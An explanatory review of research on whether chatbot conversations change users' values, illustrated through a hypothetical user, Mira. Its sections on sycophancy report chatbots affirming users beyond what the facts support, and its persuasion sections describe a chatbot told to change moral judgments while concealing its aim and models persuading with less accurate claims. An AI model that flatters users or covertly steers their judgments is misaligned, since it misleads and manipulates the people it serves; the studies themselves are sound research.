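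The scores may also not mean the same for models as they do for people. *GYROval* (2026) discusses a study that gave six models Schwartz's PVQ-RR questionnaire. The models' answers reproduced the human pattern of compatible and conflicting values only with a particular prompting method. Without that pattern, we can infer little from a high score for self-direction about how a model will treat conformity.

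People's answers are unstable too, as the retest correlations for human values showed. It matters more for Mira whether a model's questionnaire answers predict what it will tell her. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' scores on two Schwartz questionnaires with how likely the models were to produce various replies to users' queries, using ratings from 681 people to identify the values each reply reflected. It found that the questionnaires predicted the models' behaviour poorly.

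Scoring the values in free text can be unreliable. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate how strongly the same texts supported or opposed a value, the ratings flipped between support and opposition 48% of the time. Having the models rank the texts against each other instead reduced this to 29%.

Chatbots lean toward Western, individualist views in both survey answers and advice, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the lean. But the exact sizes of the gaps aren't very reliable.

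### Values in real Claude conversations

Studies of real conversations don't rely on artificial questions. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the replies called for judgement and not mainly facts. To protect privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and list the values that the user and Claude expressed. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or desirable that seemed to shape a reply, which is a much broader definition than Schwartz's.

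The values Claude expressed most often were helpfulness (in 23.4% of these conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). These are virtues in an assistant and have little bearing on whether Mira should move out. Other values depended on the subject, and "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" came up unusually often in relationship advice. "Healthy boundaries" is not quite neutral between Mira and her parents, since it implies there should be some separation between her life and theirs. Claude also occasionally expressed filial piety.

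The researchers also classified how Claude responded to the user's values. Their percentages are shares of all 308,210 conversations, but users' values were present in only 64.3% of them, so the last column of the table gives shares of that 64.3%.

| Claude's response to the user's values | Share of all conversations | Share where the user's values were present |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 44% |
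| Mild support | 14.5% | 23% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 15% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 5% |

Claude supported the user's values in about two thirds of the conversations where the user expressed any, and resisted them in about one in twelve. It resisted strongly mostly when users wanted harmful or unethical content, such as hacking techniques. Claude also reframed values, acknowledging a concern while suggesting another way to see it, especially in conversations about mental health and relationships. Mira's therapist did much the same by asking whether Mira could love her parents and live somewhere else.

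Mirroring is a chatbot's tendency to express the values its user already shows. Huang and colleagues counted it when Claude and the user expressed the same value in a conversation. This happened in 20.1% of supportive responses, 15.3% of reframings and 1.2% of cases of strong resistance. The true rates could be higher, because the study used more than 3,000 labels for Claude's values, and "family loyalty" from a user would not match "filial duty" from Claude. They could also be lower, because the instructions for finding Claude's values included cases where it endorsed a user's value and helped them act on it, so the method itself produces some of the measured mirroring. The study also couldn't tell who expressed a value first. The data cover one company's older models, and other chatbots may mirror more or less.

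### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts support. It differs from mirroring, and either can occur without the other. If Mira writes that family comes first and a chatbot helps her plan her week around her parents, it mirrors her value without flattering her. If she admits to reading her brother's private messages and the chatbot tells her she had every right to, it is being sycophantic, whether or not it expresses her values.

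In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models still affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

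They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. The reply had a larger effect on how right they felt (1.6 and 2.1 points), perhaps because people hold less firm views about a conflict they never had. Whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to these judgments.

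The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. The results also concern judgments about one conflict, not value priorities.

Participants rated the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same chatbot again. If the people whose ratings shape a model have similar tastes, training will reward agreement. Developers can counteract this. For example, Anthropic halved the rate of overly agreeable relationship advice between two versions of Claude.

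A chatbot that agreed with everyone would entrench its users' values. Suppose two users rate conformity on a six-point scale. Mira, who rates it 5, tells the chatbot that she is staying because a good daughter doesn't leave home. Daniel, who rates it 2, says that he is moving out because nobody else has a say in his life. If the chatbot expressed a 4 to both and moved each a tenth of the way toward it, Mira would end up at 4.9 and Daniel at 2.2. An agreeable chatbot would instead praise Mira's loyalty and tell Daniel that he owes no one an explanation. It would express a 5 to her and a 2 to him, matching their own ratings, so it wouldn't draw them closer together. If the agreement made them surer of themselves, they might end up at 5.2 and 1.8, further apart than they started.

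### Whose values prevail in longer conversations

Chatbots favor some values over others, and they also tend to agree with the user. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, tested what happens when the user's values conflict with the model's. They staged ten-turn conversations between an assistant and another AI model that played the user. Each conversation involved two opposing values from Schwartz's circle, either self-direction and security or universalism and power. The researchers steered neither model, only the simulated user, or both models, and when they steered both, it was toward the same value or toward opposing ones. They steered the assistant with written instructions or by altering its internal calculations. They tracked the assistant's values with a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates them from the assistant's internal activity.

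Without steering, all three assistants in the study favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. It favoured power on average when the user pushed for power, but a user pushing for security weakened its preference for self-direction without reversing it. When the researchers steered the user and the assistant in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's original preference prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether that side was the user or the assistant.

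The probe was only moderately accurate, and the researchers did not check it against people's reading of the conversations. In some of the 48 cases, altering the internal calculations made the assistant repeat itself until it reached its length limit, so those cases should not really count as prevailing. The assistants were fairly small, openly available models (two from the Llama family and one from Qwen), and the models behind ChatGPT may behave differently.

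A model can also express a value strongly at first and then more weakly. Liscio and colleagues instructed the Qwen model to favour self-direction in conversations where the user pushed for security. The model's score for self-direction relative to security was 2.10 on the first turn and 0.4 or less on every later turn.

Kim and colleagues found a more gradual decline over 100 turns. On the first turn only, they told two models to answer as someone who either strongly values or strongly rejects benevolence. They then asked 100 questionnaire items in random order, and repeated this 50 times for each condition. The models' answers drifted toward neutral in both cases, slightly faster after the instruction to reject benevolence. A company's opening instructions may therefore matter less late in a long conversation. Reminders don't reliably solve this, since correcting the assistant whenever it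 strayed worked no better than instructing it once in Liscio and colleagues' conversations about self-direction and security.

Liscio and colleagues simulated their users, and Kim and colleagues used only a list of questions, so neither study involved real people. A real person might argue more forcefully than a simulated user, change the subject or give up. If the pattern holds in real conversations, its effect will depend on what users already value. If Mira already wants to leave home, the chatbot's lean toward independence and its tendency to agree with her both favour leaving. If she wants to stay, she will get some agreement but also some pressure toward independence.

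## Whether a conversation with a chatbot changes values

Chatbots tend to give individualist advice, but users may ignore it or already agree with it. Two experiments from 2026 measured people before and after a conversation with a chatbot. In one, the chatbots had instructions to recommend nothing. Users' value priorities shifted, but had mostly shifted back by the next task. In the other, a chatbot tried to change people's moral judgments without telling them it was doing so, and the changes were still present two weeks later.

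### A chatbot that recommends nothing

Rahman and colleagues ran sessions that lasted about half an hour and had three phases. In each phase, participants read a dilemma that a real person had posted online, wrote that person at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a third of Schwartz's questionnaire. All three dilemmas set personal goals against duties to others. One was about the 23-year-old with the signed tenancy agreement. In another, someone has been offered a better-paid job in a new city, but their partner likes where they live now. In the last, an 18-year-old wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. The order of the dilemmas varied between participants.

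Only the second phase involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (50 each). The researchers instructed each model to act as a "thinking partner" that helps people reason but never recommends a decision or argues for a value. Every conversation began with the same prewritten message asking what was worth weighing, so participants could not start with an opinion for the chatbot to agree with. They then typed freely and could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 participants used the same interface to read a fixed text that combined answers from the three models and only restated considerations already in the dilemma. In the third phase, everyone advised on a new dilemma without AI.

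The main outcome was a score for personal focus, based on each person's centred ratings:

Personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

The multipliers are the numbers of questionnaire items, so every item on the same side counts equally. Suppose Mira's centred scores are +0.1 for openness, −0.6 for self-enhancement, −0.1 for conservation and +0.5 for self-transcendence. Her personal side is −0.2 and her social side is +0.2, so her score is −0.4. This is a typical starting score, since the four groups began with averages between −0.29 and −0.47.

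Right after the conversation, personal focus had risen more in the chatbot groups than in the reading group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT (d = 0.51), 0.38 for Claude (d = 0.46) and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.37). The differences between the three chatbots were too small for the study to detect. These effects are nearly as large as the effect of half an hour of exercises praising benevolence in the experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, although the instructions in this study named no value.

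More than half of the rise came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. It rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the reading group, which adds about 0.24 to the score. Self-transcendence fell in the centred scores but hardly at all in the raw ones. Participants gave higher ratings overall after the conversation, and centring then lowers the score of any value whose raw rating stayed the same. So they reported caring more about their own success, but not much less about other people. Mira's change was somewhat different, because she moved from conformity toward self-direction, which belongs to openness.

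By the third phase, the chatbot groups no longer differed clearly from the reading group, with remaining gaps of −0.06 to +0.08 points. About a third of the narrowing came from the reading group, whose score rose by 0.11 points while the chatbot groups' scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27. Advising three strangers in a row on whether to put themselves first may move everybody in that direction. The AI-written text may also have had a slow effect. A group that saw no AI text would have helped to separate these possibilities.

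The comparison has other limits. People who talked with a chatbot spent about four minutes longer on the second phase than people who read, and had to do more, so some of the effect may come from extra thinking that any conversation partner would have prompted. The researchers did not score which side participants' advice favoured, so it is unclear whether the shift changed what anyone recommended. They also did not measure the chatbots' values with the same questionnaire. Strictly speaking, the study found a common shift rather than value convergence, because nobody knows whether users ended up closer to the values the chatbots expressed.

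### Whether participants grew more alike

People's scores can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, so Rahman and colleagues also calculated how far each person's four scores were from the average of everyone else in their group. Right after the conversation, this distance had not changed significantly in the chatbot groups. By the third phase, it had fallen by 8 to 22% in the chatbot groups and risen by 12% among the readers. The difference from the readers was statistically significant for ChatGPT and Gemini but not for Claude.

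The change was mostly in how strongly people favored some values over others. Someone who scores +1 on self-direction and −1 on conformity ranks the two in the same order as someone who scores +0.5 and −0.5, but favors self-direction more strongly. Relative to the reading group, differences in strength of preference shrank by 39% of their starting level. Differences in the order of values shrank by only 5%, which could easily be chance.

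Spread is harder to estimate than an average. The researchers report the smallest change that each test had an 80% chance of detecting. When they compared one chatbot group with the readers, this was 0.33 points, or about a quarter of the starting spread. For the direction of people's priorities on Schwartz's circle, it was 23 degrees, and the observed change was 5 degrees. The tests could therefore have missed a modest convergence.

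The written advice did not become more alike either, even though participants borrowed from the chatbots. In the re-paired comparison, their advice shared more words and meaning with their own chatbot's messages than with messages sent to another participant. The borrowing was loose, and the longest run of shared words averaged about one and a half content words. Borrowing doesn't explain the shift in values, because people who borrowed more did not shift more.

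The chatbots gave rather similar replies to different people. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where identical texts score 1, one model's replies to different people about the same dilemma averaged 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the messages people typed. The shared opening question and strict instructions must account for some of this, but it is also what we would expect if a chatbot raises similar considerations with everyone, whatever they write.

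### A chatbot told to change moral judgments

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues gave a chatbot the opposite instruction. They recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong, 53 of whom provided complete data. Participants judged eight mildly immoral acts, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor work, or a father requiring his son to become an airline pilot like him. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

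After rating each act, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud while it answered in text. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. If the rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating points, such as pressure on the person or the chance to put things right. If the rating was below 5, it brought up harm, duties and neglected alternatives. If the rating was 5, it chose a direction at random. Its instructions were to persuade through questions and comparisons and never reveal its aim. For the other four acts, a second chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. After each conversation, participants rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

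| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row has fewer people because many never rated an act below 5. Their control ratings, analysed separately, were just as flat (5.40, 5.40 and 5.37).

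Both changes were statistically significant immediately after the chat and two weeks later. The differences between the last two columns were not significant, so the paper goes too far in describing the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks.

### Regression toward the middle of the scale

The chatbot argued for a lower rating when the first rating was high and a higher one when it was low, so it always pushed ratings toward the middle. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, through regression to the mean. The averages above can't show this drift in the control acts, because they combine high and low first ratings, whose movements cancel out.

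As a rough estimate, if ratings two weeks apart correlate at .8 and the average over all acts is 5.5, regression to the mean alone would move an act first rated 7.5 to 7.1 (5.5 + 0.8 × 2) and an act first rated 3.2 to about 3.7. The actual averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Under these assumptions, regression would explain more than half of the fall but only about a third of the rise.

The paper's overall index of persuasion has the same problem. For acts that the persuasive chatbot discussed, any movement in its direction counts as positive. For control acts, a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative. A participant might first rate two acts 8 and 3, and later 7 and 4. If the persuasive chatbot argued for both changes, the index averages 0.23. If both were control acts, the same ratings give 0.10. This scoring alone creates a gap of 0.13, about the same as the gap Teng and colleagues report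 at two weeks (0.16 against 0.03).

A supplementary analysis checked for regression to the mean by splitting the control acts into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Neither group's ratings changed significantly over the few minutes of the chat, while ratings of the discussed acts moved in both directions. The immediate effect therefore looks real, though the evidence is weaker for leniency (p = .045) than for strictness (p = .008).

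The two-week effect is less certain. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings of control acts that had started above 5 fell significantly, though no chatbot had discussed those acts. Ratings of the discussed acts stayed where they were, so the gap between the two narrowed. Teng and colleagues nevertheless take this pattern as a sign that the persuasion lasted. Settling the question requires comparing the change from first rating to follow-up for discussed acts with the change for control acts that started at the same level. In the supplement, Teng and colleagues test the two intervals separately and do not make this comparison. The move toward strictness is probably too large to be regression to the mean alone, but it is based on only 26 people.

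Talking about cats is also a weak comparison. People who spend five minutes on the pressures a manager might face may soften a harsh first rating, even if no one is trying to persuade them. A chatbot that discussed the act without steering users either way would have been a better control.

Despite its title, the paper measured moral judgments of particular acts, not values. The chatbot could argue for leniency about a manager and strictness about a father with the same participant, so it was not pushing a single value in one direction. Participants did not rate new acts of the same kind afterwards. If a deeper standard had changed, their views on punishment should have changed too, but those views moved only slightly and inconsistently. Participants may have taken away just a few points about one manager and one father.

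### Advice and framing

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, within weeks of its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. American participants then read a transcript of one of these answers before responding to one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, they can be saved by switching the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, they can be saved by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

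Participants' verdicts followed the advice in both versions, and in the bridge version the advice reversed the majority view. Telling participants that the advice came from a chatbot rather than a human moral advisor made almost no difference.

The participants in this experiment did not talk with ChatGPT, and the researchers measured only one verdict, immediately after the advice. They analysed only the 767 of their 1,851 recruits who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this from the outset, but it selects attentive readers, so the effect on an average user could be smaller.

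A partial replication in Japan had mixed results. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, compared people who read advice from ChatGPT or an expert with 111 people from an earlier survey who had read no advice. Advice changed verdicts about switching the trolley, on which people without advice were evenly split. It did not significantly change verdicts about pushing the stranger, which only 23% of people without advice approved of. Ikeda suggests that advice has less effect on decisions based on strong negative emotions. If so, a chatbot could more easily change Mira's mind about how often to visit her parents than persuade her to stop caring for her brother.

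In 2022, ChatGPT's contradictory answers would have pushed different users in different directions. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that its advice on two famous moral dilemmas later became more utilitarian from one version to the next, giving more weight to the number of lives saved. Advice that favors one side would push most users toward that side.

A chatbot can also influence people by presenting the same facts in terms of different values. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with a neutral chatbot or with one of two that framed accurate facts to favour a higher or lower budget. On average, people moved in the direction of the framing. But about a third of conservatives who talked with the chatbot favouring cuts, and over half of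 liberals who talked with the one favouring increases, became firmer in their original view. Views on defence spending are attitudes rather than values, and the chatbots appealed to values that people already had. The resistance resembles what some psychologists expect in therapy, where a client may reject a view too far from their own.

### Personality and personal topics

None of these participants talked about their own lives. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doing so makes a difference, although it measured how people see their own personality, not their values. In the study, 92 Americans rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100%, and then talked with GPT-4o for five to fifteen minutes. A random half talked about personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money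 were no object, and the rest about impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. All of them then rated themselves again. To measure the traits the chatbot showed, the researchers had GPT-4o fill in the same scale 100 times and averaged its answers.

People's self-ratings were closer to GPT-4o's after personal conversations. The total distance across the 20 traits fell from 4.19 to 3.83, out of a possible 20. After impersonal conversations, it fell from 4.55 to 4.38, which was not a significant change. The difference between the two groups was significant (p = .026), and longer conversations were associated with larger changes.

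These changes are small. A fall of 0.36 over 20 traits is just under 2 percentage points per trait, and about 1 point more than in the impersonal group. The changes may also have little to do with GPT-4o in particular. Twelve of the traits were positive, and GPT-4o presumably rated itself highly on them. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat about their dreams might rate themselves more kindly, and so end up closer to GPT-4o without having picked up anything from it. Farson faced the same problem with therapy clients. The solution is again to compare each person with a second partner, such as a chatbot with a gloomier or more reserved character.

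Li and colleagues also report that people in the personal group became more similar to each other, with the average distance between two of them falling by about 5%. Their test treats the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 people as independent, but each person appears in 45 of those pairs, so the test greatly understates the uncertainty.

The result still gives some reason to think that conversations about oneself have more effect than conversations about cats. This fits with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, in which people who discussed a real conflict of their own with an affirming chatbot came away more certain that they were right. Neither study measured value priorities. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that personal stakes could make the influence on values larger or longer-lasting, and that their study can't show whether they do.

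Personal stakes may also make people harder to influence. Mira has thought about her brother's care for years, while a participant reading about a stranger's brother has thought about his care for three minutes. This would fit with Cheng and colleagues' experiments, in which replies had a larger effect when the conflict was imagined.

### Whether users notice

Krügel and colleagues have the best evidence that people underestimate a chatbot's influence. When asked what they would have decided without the advice, 80% of participants said they would have decided the same. But these hypothetical verdicts differed with the advice participants had read almost as much as their real ones did, so participants had largely failed to discount its influence. They thought other people more suggestible, and only 67% said that the others would have made the same judgment without advice. Participants may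 have underreported the chatbot's influence partly to appear consistent, since few people like to say that a chatbot made up their mind.

In Li and colleagues' study, 72% of the people who had discussed personal topics said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. This is not surprising, because the average change was so small.

Teng and colleagues state that their participants were unaware of the persuasion, but they inferred this from ratings of how likeable and convincing the two chatbots were, which did not differ significantly. Someone can find a chatbot likeable and still suspect it of steering them. Asking participants at the end what they thought the chatbot was trying to do would have provided better evidence. Rahman and colleagues also collected ratings of trust, likeability and quality, which did not predict whose values shifted. This suggests that liking a chatbot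 is at most weakly linked to being influenced by it, but the ratings don't show whether anyone noticed the shift.

People who use chatbots for their own problems sometimes notice an influence. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), an interview study of people who asked AI for help with personal relationships, a participant called Jimmy said he had absorbed the ways of communicating that AI had taught him. Another, Maggie, sometimes felt that her partner was dating the AI instead of her. A few participants had begun to doubt themselves or feared losing what made them distinctive. These remarks come from a small group and concern ways of talking more than values.

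*Rewriting the Self* (2026) studied people whose stories an AI tool had retold in a more constructive light. Their responses depended on how much the new version resembled them, how well it fitted their values and how attainable it seemed. Some regarded AI as objective and free of judgment. If Mira thinks of a chatbot this way, she has little reason to ask whose values are behind its account of her life. And if the account sounds like her, she may mistake a change of emphasis for her own insight, much as Krügel and colleagues' participants mistook the advice for their own opinion.

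### Why some effects fade and others last

| Study | Instruction to persuade | Outcome | Duration | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | None; told not to recommend anything | Value priorities | Largely gone by the next task | Not asked; ratings of the chatbot did not predict the shift |
| Teng and colleagues | Yes, concealed | Moral judgments of the acts discussed | Still present at two weeks, though regression may explain part of it | Inferred from ratings of the chatbot |
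| Krügel and colleagues | None, but the text argued for one side | One moral judgment | Measured only right after reading | 80% said they would have judged the same without advice |
| Wise and colleagues | Yes, through value framing | Attitude to defence spending | Measured only right after the chat | Participants did not know about the framing |
| Li and colleagues | None | Self-rated personality | Measured only right after the chat | 72% of the personal-topic group noticed no change |

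Two studies measured the effect again later. It lasted two weeks in Teng and colleagues' study and faded within minutes in Rahman and colleagues'. These results may not conflict, because the studies measured different things. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts each time. A participant who had heard that the manager might be under pressure from his family could recall that point two weeks later, or just recall having decided that the manager wasn't so bad. Rahman and colleagues asked about general priorities, after a new dilemma that brought its own considerations to mind.

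Rahman and colleagues explain their result by saying that values a situation brings to mind guide judgment at that moment and then recede. An argument about a particular case can keep influencing how a person judges that case. For example, for a few minutes after Mira talks with a chatbot about the flat, she might give her own success more weight in whatever she thinks about. Two weeks later that effect has passed, but she may still remember the point that her brother copes better with a fixed routine than with a sister who is always exhausted. Her judgment about moving out has changed without any change in her priorities.

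The chatbots' instructions also differed. One chatbot spent five minutes arguing for a position chosen to oppose the participant's rating, while the others were instructed not to argue for any position. It would be surprising if the two approaches had equally lasting effects.

Researchers could test this explanation by swapping the two studies' measurements. They could ask Rahman and colleagues' participants about the same dilemma two weeks later, when some effect on their advice might remain even though their priorities had settled. They could also ask Teng and colleagues' participants about new acts of favouritism or parental pressure. The explanation predicts little change there, because those participants had learned points about particular cases. A lasting change in their answers about the new acts would be much better evidence that a chatbot had altered a value.

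## Persuasion that lasts and the effects of repeated use

If a chatbot changes Mira's mind about the flat tonight, she may change it back by next month. Even a lasting change would not show that a year of such conversations produces value drift. Experiments with tens of thousands of people show that one conversation can change an attitude, and in several experiments part of the change remained weeks later. Researchers have run far fewer trials of repeated use, and those described here did not measure values.

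### One conversation about politics

The largest persuasion experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models, covering 707 political issues in all. The models were instructed to persuade participants of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, people moved 11.8 points toward that position after talking with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 10.5 points with GPT-4.5 and 9.1 points with Grok-3.

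A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so an average increase of 10 points in agreement would have shrunk to about 4.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found similar persistence in experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. They say the effect on candidate preference was larger than that of typical video advertisements. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations moved people toward the candidate they liked less.

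Facts seem to account for most of chatbots' persuasive effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told models to provide facts and evidence, people's views moved by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods that are more personal did worse than that simple instruction. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and in deep canvassing the persuader listens without judging and invites people to talk about their experiences. Giving a model information about the person added less than half a point. This doesn't fit well with the idea that chatbots influence people as therapists might, by understanding them, although nine minutes may be too short for feeling understood to matter much. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

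It is less clear whether people have to converse with the model. In the same experiments, talking with GPT-4o changed attitudes 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference for GPT-4.5 was 3.6 points. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive exchanges nor messages tailored to the reader were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The results might differ because conversations persuade partly by being longer and including more facts. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, far more than fit into 200 words.

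*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that models are now also more persuasive than skilled people. This makes deliberate persuasion by chatbots more serious, but it provides little evidence about chatbots that haven't been told to persuade.

### Facts and conspiracy theories

Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in political attitudes. In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

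In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same team investigated what caused the effect. It persisted when the researchers revealed the AI's aim, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform rather than persuade, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the dialogue with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without facts or arguments. Factual argument was associated with larger reductions in belief, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy were not.

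Knowing what the AI was trying to do therefore gave people little protection. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Changing their minds anyway may be reasonable, because a good reason to doubt a conspiracy theory is still good when it comes from someone who wants to persuade you. It is more worrying when the AI's claims are false, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

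### Writing with an opinionated assistant

A chatbot can also influence people by supplying words for them to use. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions that 500 independent judges found in the posts, and it shifted the writers' own attitudes in a survey afterwards. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), research has found such shifts across a range of social issues, often without the writers noticing the influence.

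Everyday tasks might therefore matter more than they seem. Suppose Mira asks a chatbot only for help with a message to her mother, and it drafts, "I need to put myself first for a while." If she sends it, she will have to defend that sentence to her family, and she may come to believe it. The experiments with essays praising benevolence suggest this can happen with values, at least when people openly argue for one. Jakesch and colleagues' participants wrote about social media and were surveyed right after, so the study doesn't show how long the shift lasted.

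### Why these results may not carry over to values

Most of these models had instructions to win an argument. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions when Mira complains about her mother, so any influence on her values has to come from what it habitually emphasizes. The difference in instructions may also be why the effect Rahman and colleagues found faded sooner than the one Teng and colleagues found.

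The questions were also narrow, and facts about a policy can change someone's view of it without changing their values. No fact can prove to Mira that independence matters more than obedience. Arguing from facts, the method that works best on political and factual questions, is therefore less suited to changing what people care about.

Participants were also not seeking comfort. A person in distress may be more open to a new way of seeing things, or may ignore every suggestion because they only want to be heard.

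Personal conversations could be more influential than political ones, partly because people choose to have them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) points out that a campaign's chatbot can persuade only people who agree to talk with it. Survey experiments require people to take part, so they probably overstate the effect in an election. For human campaigning, the paper's best guess is a long-term effect of just 0.05 percentage points. Mira, by contrast, opens ChatGPT herself several nights a week because she wants to talk.

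### Acting on advice

What people do after a conversation may matter more than what they agree with during it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, has tested how often people act on a chatbot's advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies.

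Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Much of the 75.6% must therefore reflect how readily people act on any suggestion, or say that they have. Even among people with very severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. The share was 77.7% when GPT-4o had personal information about the participant and 73.6% when it did not.

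The researchers measured mood and well-being but not values. Discussing a personal issue had no lasting advantage for well-being over discussing hobbies, and people felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards.

Following advice could plausibly change a person's values. Suppose GPT-4o suggests that Mira spend one evening a week away from home. If she does, she will find out how her family copes and whether she enjoys the time. That experience could change her priorities long after she has forgotten the conversation. But she might have been planning an evening out anyway. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests that they weren't only hearing their own plans repeated. However, the researchers did not assign surprising advice at random.

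### Trials lasting days or weeks

Trials of repeated use have mostly tested whether chatbots make people lonely or dependent. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants used it for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial, which is the length of three therapy sessions.

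The study measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, but not values. Loneliness and socializing both fell slightly over the four weeks. The study had no group without the chatbot, so the season or some other outside event could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent than others who had started at the same level. But they chose how long to use it, and a bad month could make someone lonelier and also lead them to use it more.

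A later analysis of the same trial, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gives stronger evidence because it compares the randomly assigned topics. Among participants assigned personal topics, the share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 31.6% to 43.2%. It barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics (20.2% to 19.0%). The share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% in the personal group. Participants could choose both, and most still wanted a human, so AI was more often an addition than a replacement.

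Mira's preference about whom to confide in, though not itself a value, affects how much influence a chatbot could have, since each personal conversation may make the next one more likely. Shi and colleagues also found this effect after a single conversation. In two experiments, people talked for five minutes about an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a person.

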